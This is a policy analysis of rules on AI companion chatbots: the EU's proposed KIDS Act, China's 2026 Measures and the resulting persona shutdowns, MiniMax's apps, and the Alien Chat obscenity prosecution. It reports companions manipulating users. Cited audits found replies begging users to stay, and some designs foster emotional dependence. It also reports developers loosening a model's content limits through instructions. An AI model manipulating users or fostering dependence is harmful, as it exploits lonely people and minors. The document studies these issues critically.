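- assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small companies needn't do the monitoring
- let parents enable and control access for children under 13

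A chatbot that is part of a social network, video platform or game couldn't switch on automatically or appear prominently. The service couldn't encourage minors to use it and would have to make opting out easy.

These duties would apply to every user unless the provider had established through age assurance that the person was over 18. A provider that didn't want to check ages could therefore give everyone the version for minors, though it would still need a way to recognise children under 13 so it could put their parents in control.

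If the user was a minor, the companion that pleads would be much easier to act against under this proposal than under the AI Act. An authority would have to show that the companion simulated a relationship in a way likely to create dependence, but wouldn't have to prove a purposeful technique, a distorted decision or significant harm. (China already bans providers from inducing dependence.) Roeingh notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover how companies train their models, although training can produce the warm, agreeable manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend. That gap may be smaller than it looks, because the duty covers the system's behaviour regardless of what produced it.

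The Commission has described the proposal in stronger terms than the draft supports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. But under Article 14, a provider could still offer a 15-year-old a friendly persona if it could show that dependence was unlikely.

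### Enforcement and foreign providers

Existing authorities, rather than a new regulator, would enforce the KIDS Act, using the investigation and enforcement powers they already have. Galissaire explains that the authorities that enforce the AI Act would oversee chatbots, while those that enforce the DSA would oversee social media, gaming platforms and app stores. A social network with a built-in companion could therefore answer to both sets of authorities over the same feature, and the proposal calls for them to coordinate.

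The AI Act already gives authorities jurisdiction over foreign providers, but it requires them to appoint an EU representative only for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A small American company whose companion runs on another firm's model might therefore have no representative in the EU, and a fine could be as hard to collect as Italy's. As a last resort, the authorities could order internet companies to restrict access to the companion.

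Including app stores could do more. Apple and Google have too much business in Europe to ignore its regulators, so duties on them give the EU some control over an app even when it can't reach the developer, though not over the app's website.

### Stricter age limits for social media

The proposal would set a minimum age for social media and video-sharing services that it doesn't set for chatbots.

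| Age | Social media and video-sharing services | AI companions and chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 13 | No account, apart from some parent-controlled video services for young children | Access through parental controls |
| 13 and 14 | Limited account that a parent sets up, with at most an hour's use a day | Article 14 protections |
| 15 to 17 | Own account, with safety protections | Article 14 protections |
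| 18 and over | No age restriction | No Article 14 protections once the provider has established the user's age |

An earlier draft apparently went further. Two days before the announcement, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids*, citing Reuters, reported plans to restrict under-15s' access to chatbots and games as well. The Commission dropped or softened these plans before publication.

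Galissaire asks why a child under 13 couldn't have a social media account but could use a companion with a parent's approval. The two may well carry different risks, but she argues that the distinction should rest on evidence. The YouGov survey of French families that she reports gives some reason to doubt parental control. 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought their children did. Among the children of that age who use generative AI, 14% confide in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in helping their children with AI, and 42% said they had none.

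The Commission's choice is defensible, though. Companions and general-purpose chatbots share one set of rules, so an age limit for both would also stop a 12-year-old from using ChatGPT for homework. A limit for companions alone would avoid that, but children could then move to general-purpose chatbots, and providers would have a reason to label their companions as assistants.

According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, the public could comment on the Act until 26 November 2026, and the Commission will summarise the responses for Parliament and the Council. Parliament had asked for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions a year earlier, so it may try to put one back into the Act.

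### Can anyone measure dependence?

Providers would have to predict dependence before launch, although it may take months to develop. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless alone, but together the messages may teach the child to turn to the chatbot instead of other people. The same design could affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. It is also hard to separate comfort that helps a lonely teenager from comfort that makes them rely on the companion.

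One reply is that the duty concerns design likely to create dependence, so nobody needs to diagnose a particular child. Regulators could also test directly for some of the warning signs. Roeingh mentions chatbots that act upset when the child leaves, present themselves as irreplaceable or draw the child away from human relationships. An audit by De Freitas and colleagues has already measured the first, and an authority could repeat it in a few days. Such tests would miss new tactics but give providers a clearer idea of what to avoid.

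The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes the decision to cover companions and general-purpose chatbots together. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, wants the protections clearly defined and independently verified. Independent checks matter because a provider that profits from attachment has little reason to look hard for it. The exemption for micro and small companies is harder to defend, because small developers may well make many companion apps, and if dependence takes months to appear, monitoring after launch is the best chance of noticing it.

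Limiting memory avoids some of this difficulty, because an authority does not need to measure anyone's feelings to check whether a chatbot uses earlier conversations. The Commission reasons that lasting memory lets a system build up sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. But memory can also protect a child. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts in the evening and returns the next day to a chatbot with no memory of them. The exception for safety covers this case but reduces privacy, because a provider must keep some record of the disclosure to use it the next day.

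### Age checks and privacy

A provider can't identify minors without also checking adults. In comments on the DSA guidelines, the EDPB (2025), the board of EU data protection authorities, said that children's safety must be balanced with the privacy of all internet users, including children. The privacy risk is greater with companions, because even a record of who uses one can be sensitive.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, answered that platforms could use the EU's age-verification app. The app relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets people prove one fact without revealing anything else. Euractiv reported that the platform would learn only whether the user was old enough.

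This is a good answer for social media, where the proposal would require providers to verify the age of new users. It is weaker for chatbots, whose providers would need only age assurance. An EU official told reporters that this can mean inferring age from a person's behaviour or card details. For a companion, inferring age from behaviour could mean analysing intimate conversations, which is arguably more intrusive than a proof that reveals one fact. The looser requirement could reduce privacy unless the final law steers chatbot providers towards the app or something like it.

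OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* also supports "privacy-preserving age assurance", along with safeguards against manipulative output, so the largest chatbot provider doesn't object to age checks in principle. Companies that sell companions to adults will probably want age checks too, because without them they would have to sell adults a companion with no memory between conversations.

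### The Digital Fairness Act and adults

Adults would gain little from the KIDS Act. The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, is more relevant to them. It covers manipulative design, the protection of vulnerable adults and more central enforcement.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an existing consumer law, bans practices that distort consumers' decisions about a product, and the Commission's guidance counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. A regulator needn't prove significant harm, so a companion that begs a user to stay, or offers a paid upgrade at an emotional moment, may be easier to challenge under this directive than under the AI Act. But the directive's general test is how an average consumer would react, and an average consumer may resist a plea that a lonely person can't. The directive has a stricter standard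 for vulnerable groups, but lists infirmity, age and credulity as the causes of vulnerability. The Commission reads the list broadly, yet a provider could still dispute whether it includes loneliness. Explicit protection for vulnerable adults could settle this, and with specific rules on manipulative design, authorities wouldn't have to argue about each farewell message under a general standard.

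Central enforcement would matter most for small foreign providers. National authorities currently enforce consumer law, and the Commission coordinates joint cases but can't fine traders. An authority in a small country has little reason to spend a year pursuing an app with a few thousand local users. A central authority could count users across the EU, and a provider willing to leave one small market would find it much harder to leave all 27 member states.

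## China's 2026 rules and the shutdown of companion features

China already has binding versions of several rules that the EU is still debating. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, which took effect on 15 July. By that evening three of the country's best-known general-purpose chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, had closed or were closing the features that let people build and talk to their own personas, although the Measures didn't require them to.

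### Sustained emotional interaction

A service falls under the Measures if it uses AI to imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and offers the public in China sustained emotional interaction. Article 2 counts care, companionship and support in any medium as such interaction, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text. The article exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. A homework helper could therefore lose its exemption if pupils confide in it every night.

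The word "sustained" was not in the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published in December, which covered any AI service that imitates human traits and interacts emotionally with people. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, pointed out that this could describe nearly every public chatbot. They also described a test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft technical standards. A dialogue would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system recognises emotions, the results change its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style.

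Hong's test would give engineers something to measure, but it wouldn't settle how much conversation counts as sustained interaction. Lü (2026) reported in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* that regulators still hadn't published detailed standards when the shutdowns were announced. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) also criticise the Measures for not making clear which companies count as providers. They want the rules on vulnerable groups to consider a user's mental condition, which would help a depressed 30-year-old whom age-based protections miss.

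### Dependence at any age

The Measures protect adults more than the EU's proposed KIDS Act would. Two bans in Article 8 apply to users of any age. The first bars providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. The second bars emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests.

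Lawyers could dispute how much a regulator has to prove. The summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) suggests that dependence and damaged relationships are parts of one breach, whereas Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats them as alternatives. On the first reading, the CAC would find harm as hard to prove as authorities do under the EU's AI Act. It could instead rely on Article 10, which forbids providers from designing a service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. An internal target for hours of use might then be enough evidence, even if nobody had come to harm.

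Article 19 comes closest to addressing companions that plead with users to stay. When a user asks to leave by button, voice command or keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and can't obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. It isn't clear whether an ordinary "goodnight" counts as a request or whether the user has to give a set command.

Under article 18, providers must tell all users that they are talking to an AI and remind them to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. Some English summaries, including Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, link the two-hour reminder to signs of overuse, but City-Yuwa's translation applies it to all users. When a user shows signs of dependence, providers must show a separate pop-up repeating that the replies come from an AI. This is probably the weakest part of the Measures,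 since disclosure seems to do little to reduce attachment.

### Minors and users in crisis

Article 14 bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and other "virtual intimate relationships" for everyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use any other service the Measures cover. A 15-year-old can therefore talk to an AI tutor with a warm personality without asking anyone, but not to a virtual boyfriend or grandmother. The article doesn't mention friends, so providers have to guess whether a persona that acts as a best friend is "intimate".

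Providers must also offer a minor mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. They must let guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of use, block particular characters and limit spending. If a provider identifies a user as a minor, it must switch them to this mode or take other measures that national rules allow, and give them a way to appeal.

The crisis protocol in article 13 has two levels. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must produce calming replies and encourage the person to seek help. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 requires the provider to collect these contact details at registration. This protocol could save lives, but some people confide in a chatbot because they don't want their family to know,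 and they may say less if they learn that the provider could contact someone.

The draft went further and required a human to take over the conversation when a user brought up self-harm. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation could make matters worse. The final text dropped this requirement, although some Chinese press reports in July still described it as law.

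| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, with listed exemptions |
| Self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's permission | No virtual intimate relationships; consent for other services under 14 |
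| Older users | No simulated relatives | Guidance on healthy use and prominent risk warnings |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |

Most of these changes eased the burden on companies, but the rule for minors became stricter. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes the draft's ban on simulated relatives for older users, which the final rules dropped. Chen's (2026) *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* reports that the state now encourages using the technology for childcare and for companionship for older people.

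### Assessments, app stores and fines

Under article 22, a provider must assess its service's safety and file a report with the provincial internet regulator when it:

- launches a service or adds a relevant feature
- makes a major change by using new technology
- has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- runs a service that may threaten national security or the public interest

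Regulators can also demand an assessment in other cases. New apps need one at launch even if they have few users, but a small app that was already running in July may have nothing to file until it adds a feature. The assessment covers hours of use, users' ages and the handling of crises. As Just Security notes, it has no category for emotional dependence, even though that is a major focus of the law.

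App stores must check these assessments and other required filings. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse it, display a warning, suspend it or remove it. The EU has only proposed to include app stores in its rules on companions.

The fines are negligible for a company the size of ByteDance. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators start with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem, and can suspend new registrations. They can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) if it refuses to comply or the breach is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan if people's life or health is harmed. The regulator's power to order a provider to stop the service, and its hold over the rest of the company's business in China, matter more than the fines.

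China has much less control over companies based elsewhere. The Measures cover services offered to the public in China but don't mention foreign providers, and the law firm Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to apply to offshore companies. China's general rules on generative AI expressly cover such companies.

### How the assistants withdrew their personas

Chinese apps call custom personas "agents", a word they also use for tools that write documents or look things up. The withdrawal took about two weeks:

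- **26 June:** Shanghai's internet regulator announced that a campaign had removed more than 14,000 agents that broke the rules, including "one-click undressing" and gambling agents. It had also briefed nearly 100 platforms on the law.
- **30 June:** Tencent closed Yuanbao's agents.
- **3 July:** ByteDance and Alibaba announced that Doubao and Qwen would follow. Many users saw the notices the next day.
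- **10 July:** Qwen ended its humanlike and user-built agents.
- **14 July:** NetEase Cloud Music closed Miaoshi, a smaller service.
- **15 July:** Doubao and Qwen ended their remaining agent services.

The last step happened unevenly. Cheng (2026) found in *告别“赛博恋人”？* that users could still open recommended agents in both apps that afternoon, but could no longer create agents in Doubao. Doubao's agent tab was gone by evening.

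Doubao had 382 million monthly users and Qwen had 167 million, according to the app tracker QuestMobile (ifeng Tech, *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜*, 2026). Yuanbao had already fallen below 100 million before it closed its agents, according to figures from another tracker, Xsignal, in Du and Luo's *AI App半年考* (2026). But these numbers cover all users of the assistants, and neither ByteDance nor Alibaba has published how many people kept a companion. The only count seems to be an old one from ByteDance, which said people had built more than 8 million agents by 2024, when Doubao had 26 million monthly users (The Next Web, *Doubao's AI companions are gone*). Many of those agents were presumably tools or quickly abandoned experiments, so headlines about millions of bereaved users are guesses.

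Alibaba told Qwen users to copy, screenshot or export anything they wanted to keep before the shutdown, after which they lost access to their agents' settings and past conversations. Doubao users could read and save theirs until 15 October. After that, ByteDance would handle the data under its privacy policy, and nobody would be able to view or recover it in Doubao.

The Next Web reported that the Measures give users no right to take their data with them, but article 16 does require providers to let them copy their chat history. It's unclear whether Doubao's method was good enough. In Huxiu's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), a woman with tens of thousands of messages told the Economic Observer that she had to scroll through and select them one by one. The right to copy covers only text, so even a perfect transcript wouldn't have restored the character. Article 20 requires advance notice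 of a closure but sets no minimum period. Doubao gave 12 days, and Qwen gave seven for its humanlike agents.

### What the law required and what the companies chose

The Measures allow personas, including romantic ones for adults. Doubao could have kept its personas if it had established users' ages, kept intimate characters away from minors, filed an assessment, and built the reminders and crisis protocol. Doubao and Qwen also closed agents that only did tasks, although the Measures exempted them.

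Both companies left the reason vague. Doubao's notice cited an adjustment to product functions, and neither company answered Caixin's questions for *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). A ByteDance employee told the Economic Observer, in an article republished by Huxiu, that the Measures were the direct cause. The employee said Doubao couldn't review every agent before and during use because hundreds of millions of users were making them for all kinds of purposes. Some people had drawn an agent meant for practising spoken English into romantic conversation. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law in Beijing, said much the same in Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), explaining that a platform that can't tell which tools have become companions finds it safer to shut off access.

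Financial considerations probably also contributed to the shutdown. Analysts quoted in *豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (Bao, 2026) said that persona chats used a lot of computing power and earned little. A more profitable feature might have justified the work of checking users' ages.

Some companion apps stayed open, which is the best evidence that the companies had a choice. ByteDance kept Maoxiang (some translations call it Catbox), an app built for chatting with personas. The AI company MiniMax, which runs the similar app Xingye, told the Economic Observer that it had a compliance plan and didn't intend to make major changes. Experts interviewed for Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) also said that the Measures leave room for custom agents. So the law set the deadline and made companions riskier to offer, but the companies decided to remove nearly everything. Lü found users complaining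 about that decision too, and some asked why the platforms hadn't just checked people's identities.

Closing the agents doesn't fully solve the companies' problem, because someone could still describe a character in an ordinary Doubao chat and talk to it every day. If that became sustained emotional interaction, the exemption for assistants would no longer apply, and the provider might find these conversations harder to spot than those with a labelled persona.

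### Where the users went

ByteDance pointed Doubao users to Maoxiang, where they could recreate a persona. Reports differ on how much old data they could bring, but Huxiu and The Next Web agree that the memory of past conversations couldn't be moved. Although the law was meant to discourage unhealthy attachment, it sent one user from Doubao, a free assistant, to an app that sells more time with the character. She gave up on Maoxiang because of the interface, the advertising and a message after 15 to 20 minutes of chat that her "energy" had run out. To continue, she could wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan a month.

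Sixth Tone reports that several other chatbots saw an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen, but it doesn't name the chatbots or give figures. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) describes some people uploading their old chats to other apps to try to bring a partner back. These accounts show that some users moved, but not what share of them did.

Usage data doesn't show whether people left because of the shutdown or where they went. *AI App月报* (Du and Luo, 2026) reports Xsignal's figures for July, the month of the shutdown. Doubao rose by 0.17% to 529 million monthly users, while Qwen fell by 14.55% to 177 million, a loss of about 30 million. The loss of personas may not be the cause, since DeepSeek, which wasn't part of the shutdown, fell by 15.9%. ByteDance's study app fell by 40%, so the school holidays may explain part of the decline. Most of the users Qwen lost can't have gone to the main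 companion apps, which are much smaller. Maoxiang had about 3.9 million monthly users in June, down from a peak of more than 6 million, and Xingye had 4.6 million in December 2025.

These sizes also explain why totals for the big assistants can't settle the question. If a million people had left Doubao for Maoxiang, Maoxiang would have grown by a quarter, but Doubao would have shrunk by only about 0.2%. Monthly figures for Maoxiang and Xingye after July would show such a shift, but nobody seems to have published them. Kim (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다*, reported in September that the data company Analysys had identified companion services as a growth area among Chinese AI apps. That suggests demand continued after the summer, though not that it came from the same people.

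New products appeared too. Two days before the deadline, the games company miHoYo released an AI companion on the games store Steam, and people downloaded it more than 100,000 times within a day. The robot maker UBTech announced humanoid companions for adults starting at 119,800 yuan (more than $16,000), which is too expensive for many people to consider as a replacement for a free app.

There is no good evidence that users moved to foreign services. Reports of a shift abroad concern developers, including a technology executive who had decided to sell plain tools in China and companions overseas. Users may have switched to foreign services with a VPN, but Chinese app statistics would show little of that use.

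Moving to another app within China differs from the displacement that worries regulators elsewhere, because the Measures clearly cover Maoxiang and Xingye. In principle, users who move to these apps are better protected than before, with an app store checking the provider's paperwork. The bigger risk is small apps that ignore the rules. As Just Security points out, the largest platforms closed their personas while smaller platforms kept running.

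### Distress and relief

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years, and told Fu she cried for days. Yang Shuming's boyfriend died in a car accident in late June. She built a persona with his cloned voice and their shared memories, and four days after finishing it, she learned it would be shut down. "It felt like losing him again," she told China News Weekly for *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026).

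Some of the people who lost a companion were young. Ruirui, a pupil about to start her last year of school, had been insulted by classmates over a leg condition. She talked for more than 200 days to a persona based on a singer, and her one standing instruction was that it not look down on her. If she is under 18, the Measures are meant to protect her from a virtual partner, but they don't replace the comfort she got from the persona. Another user, Wu Han, said her "gentle older sister" character turned cold in April and told her she was too young to ask for hugs. She suspected that the platform had begun adjusting its characters months before the deadline.

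Angry users uninstalled the apps and organised calls to the authorities. Some suspected that the government wanted women to give up virtual boyfriends and have children, but Fu's report contains no evidence for this. The American suicide cases, which Chinese policy circles often discuss, are a more likely influence on the rules.

The extent of the distress is hard to judge because journalists look for the people who were hurt most. Cheng counted 344 complaints about agents on one consumer site on 15 July, but some were about billing, and most people who lose a chatbot don't file a complaint. A survey of 612 users of companion apps in mainland China, cited by The Next Web, found that more attached users reported less loneliness and greater wellbeing. Participants answered only once, so the survey can't show that the apps caused either.

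Just Security reports that parents of heavy users felt relief, but there is even less evidence of how many did. Their concern is understandable. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and didn't want to talk with real people. These answers may partly reflect a temporary mood, but even half that share would be a lot of children.

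### Real names and borrowed identities

Age assurance should be easier in China than in Europe, because apps can require a phone number or national identity number for registration, and the identity number gives a date of birth. Games companies already use this system to limit minors' playing time. But it checks only the identity entered, so a child can register with a parent's number, and Just Security reports that minors do this.

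Some apps weren't using the system fully. Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the Measures took effect, said only that the app "may" require age verification. The app could turn on minor mode if users identified themselves as underage, but otherwise users or their guardians had to do it. Minor mode leaves only four personas (a physics teacher, an English teacher, a homework helper and a tutor in classical Chinese), so a teenager who wants an AI boyfriend has good reason not to turn it on.

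Other companion apps adopted stronger age checks after Southern Metropolis Daily reported in May that its reporters could skip the "youth mode" with one tap and that some apps charged to unlock intimate scenes. Zhumengdao now requires anyone who claims to be an adult to verify their real name, and EchoMe has built the same check into the version it wants to return to the app stores. Minors can no longer pass as adults just by lying about their age, though they can still use borrowed documents. The check also reduces adults' privacy, because the company can connect a verified name to their most intimate conversations.

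### Enforcement since July

On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month national campaign to protect minors online. According to Southern Metropolis Daily, the first stage targeted AI software with harmful personas and suggestive or vulgar content, among other problems. In the second stage, officials were to test how easily children could enter and leave minor modes, and to check the minors' sections of app stores.

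In the days after 15 July, the newspaper's reporters went back to an app called Miaowu Xiaoshouji. It had added real-name checks, but these don't screen content, and its public characters still included sexualised images, a persona described as a 16-year-old girl and a storyline about dating one's own sister.

Officials acted against companion apps before the Measures took effect. Shanghai's regulator summoned Zhumengdao in June 2025 over vulgar content that harmed minors. In May 2026 a district office in Hangzhou told EchoMe to withdraw from the app stores and fix its faults, and the app was still missing from the stores on 21 July. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a fine under the Measures, or of a case against any provider for making users emotionally dependent.

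## Companion apps that cross China's border

China's 2026 Measures protect people in mainland China, but not the millions of people abroad who use companions made by Chinese companies. The Measures also may not bind a foreign company with users in China. The Shanghai company MiniMax makes one companion app for China and another for the rest of the world. The developers of Alien Chat sold a companion in China that ran on a foreign model, and a court sentenced them to prison.

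### From Glow to Talkie and Xingye

MiniMax released its first companion app, Glow, in China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. It disappeared from app stores in March 2023. According to KrASIA's *Talkie’s global traction puts MiniMax in AI’s top tier, but risks loom*, nobody gave an official reason, but many MiniMax staff and others in the industry blamed loose moderation. One anonymous product manager said that 80% of Glow's users had created borderline or explicit sexual content with their characters. If that figure is right, it would explain the removal, because selling pornography was already a crime in China.

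MiniMax then launched Talkie abroad in June 2023 and Xingye in China that September. *History, Reorganization and Corporate Structure*, a chapter of MiniMax's application to list in Hong Kong, calls Talkie the company's first "entertainment platform" and leaves Glow out of the milestones.

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names one model, M2-her, as the basis of both apps. They differ mainly in the rules around that model. The company stores the personal data of domestic and foreign users separately and reports, on its lawyers' advice, that it transfers none of it between the mainland and other countries.

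| | Xingye | Talkie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market | Mainland China | Other countries |
| Women among users in 2024 | About 60% | About 40% |
| Content rules | A strict filter, which Xingye needed for its licence | Looser at first, tighter from late 2024 |
| Youth mode | Yes | Yes |
| Virtual partners for under-18s | Banned since July 2026 | Depends on the law where the user lives |

Xingye's filter blocks more than sexual content. A product manager told KrASIA that users can't swear or vent when frustrated, because the character just tells them to "stay positive". That is a poor reply from a confidant, and it could put off the people who most want to talk.

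### Users and revenue

MiniMax publishes figures for Talkie and Xingye only as a pair. These come from MiniMax's listing document of December 2025:

| | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average monthly users | 2.9 million | 14.7 million | 20.1 million |
| Users who paid at least once | 120,000 | 586,000 | 1.39 million |
| Revenue | $0.8 million | $19.5 million | $18.8 million |
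| Share of revenue from advertising | None | 75% | 60% |

MiniMax sells adverts in Talkie but hasn't sold them on any scale in its other consumer products, so Talkie must have earned at least about 60% of Talkie and Xingye's combined revenue in 2025, before counting any of its subscriptions. Xingye had 4.6 million monthly users that December, according to an outside tracker. If that figure is comparable with MiniMax's own, Talkie had roughly three times as many.

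China's ban on obstructing a user's exit doesn't apply to Talkie, where De Freitas and colleagues found that 57% of replies to a farewell were manipulative. Nobody seems to have run the same audit on Xingye, so it isn't known whether Chinese users get fewer manipulative replies.

Press estimates of this business have been far too high. KrASIA reported in 2024 that MiniMax would earn $70 million that year, and that insiders considered that figure conservative. The company earned $30.5 million. The same article, also citing unnamed insiders, is the main source on Glow's removal and Xingye's filter, so those accounts deserve some caution too.

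Companions, including Talkie, have become a smaller part of MiniMax's business since 2024. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million, more than in the whole of 2025. Developers and businesses supplied 63% of it, and all the consumer products together supplied the rest. The reporting period ended two weeks before China's Measures took effect, so the results can't show how the new rules affected Xingye.

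### What a minor gets from each app

MiniMax says the youth mode in both apps closes them from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and stops the user from searching for, creating, editing or sharing characters. The company links these hours to a Chinese curfew policy for minors. This looks like a small case of spillover, since a teenager in Ohio can turn on limits based on Chinese policy, though few will. But the Measures' duties towards users identified as minors don't extend to Talkie.

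The bigger difference is that MiniMax can't offer a virtual boyfriend to a 17-year-old in Shanghai, but nothing in the Measures stops it from offering one to a 17-year-old in Manila. That user's protection depends on Philippine law, the app stores' age ratings and MiniMax's own choices. A user in Dublin is covered by the GDPR and the AI Act, though both leave gaps.

Chinese officials have the most leverage over MiniMax, which has its headquarters and most of its staff in China, but the Measures don't make them responsible for protecting foreigners. Foreign regulators have that responsibility, but most of the company's assets are outside their jurisdictions. MiniMax also runs consumer products partly through subsidiaries in Singapore, so European and American regulators have another jurisdiction to deal with.

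### Talkie's record abroad

American politics seems to have changed Talkie more than any law on AI companions has. KrASIA reports that MiniMax's leaders feared a ban in the United States and kept the app's profile low there. In October 2024, after Bloomberg reported that Chinese AI apps might face the kind of scrutiny TikTok had received, the company put more resources into content controls. Employees said that Talkie's replies to suggestive messages became notably restrained. These changes may have benefited lonely teenagers, although the American concern was about Chinese ownership rather than about them.

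Late that year, Talkie disappeared from Apple's US App Store. Chen, in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*, reported that it had been missing for about six days and that Talkie's team blamed unspecified "technical reasons". Google still offered the app, and people who already had it on an iPhone could keep using it. MiniMax declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the cause was technical, political or related to the content of the chats.

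It is also unclear whether or when Apple restored Talkie. The App Store page for *Talkie Lab* describes a toolkit of AI models, which doesn't settle the matter. Talkie and Xingye together gained 51 million new users in the first nine months of 2025, down from 55 million a year earlier. MiniMax attributes the fall to lower marketing spending, though a long absence from American iPhones could have contributed.

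There seems to be no public record of a foreign regulator penalising Talkie. MiniMax reported no material data breaches or related penalties for 2025, although the word "material" does not rule out small ones. In its listing document, the company warns investors that authorities could make it restrict or discontinue features because of obscene content from users. The warning has some basis, because the company has already lost one companion app in China.

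### The prosecution of Alien Chat's developers

Two developers, whom the press calls Wang and Li, launched Alien Chat in May 2023. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that they connected it to foreign language models without the security assessment and registration that Chinese law required. They also wrote standing instructions that loosened the models' limits on sexual content. By the time police detained them in April 2024, the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid. ComplexDiscovery reports that those users paid more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees.

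The evidence included 12,495 pieces of conversation from 150 randomly chosen paying users. The court classed 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users. The sample is weak evidence about the four-fifths of registered users who never paid, but it shows that sexual content was a normal use of the product among those who did.

Prosecutors charged the developers with disseminating obscene material for profit, a poor fit for private conversations. The Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai accepted that the material hadn't been made to spread and instead convicted them of producing obscene material for profit. It relied on China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which hold a provider responsible as the producer of generated content, and treated the altered instructions as proof of intent. The developers had reviewed characters' backgrounds but not what users and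 the model wrote. In September 2025 the court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

Both appealed. In The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, argues that Wang changed the instructions to make the companion better at meeting emotional needs, that foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway, and that users steered the conversations towards sex. Zhou has asked for experiments to test whether the same instructions would necessarily produce pornography. These could help separate the developers' contribution from the model's, if the experimenters can still get the model versions that Alien Chat used.

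The law professor Yan Erpeng goes further and questions whether a developer who supplies a tool should go to prison when the users who wrote the content with it face no charge. That is a fair objection to punishing a neutral toolmaker, but it is weaker for people who changed the tool's limits and charged for access, if the court is right about why they did it.

The appeal court in Shanghai heard the case on 14 January 2026 and adjourned it for expert opinions. A few days later, MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026) reported that the judges were considering whether to appoint recognised experts. As of early December 2026, no appeal ruling seems to be public, so the convictions aren't final.

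Even so, the case has frightened other developers. The Star cites a Beijing News report that some had lengthened their lists of banned words and invited users to test their filters. China Daily, a state newspaper, used the verdict to illustrate experts' warnings against crossing legal and ethical limits in pursuit of growth. Criminal law is a far greater threat to a small developer than the modest fines in the 2026 Measures.

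### Foreign providers with users in China

Alien Chat relied on foreign technology, but the people who ran it were in Shanghai, where police could detain them. Chinese authorities would find it harder to act against a California company that offered a companion directly to people in Chengdu.

The Measures arguably cover such a company, because their scope depends on offering a service to the public in mainland China, not on where the provider has its office. But unlike the 2023 rules on generative AI, they don't mention services from abroad, which suggests that the drafters had domestic companies in mind. Duties such as filing an assessment with a provincial regulator also make little sense for a provider that isn't based in a Chinese province.

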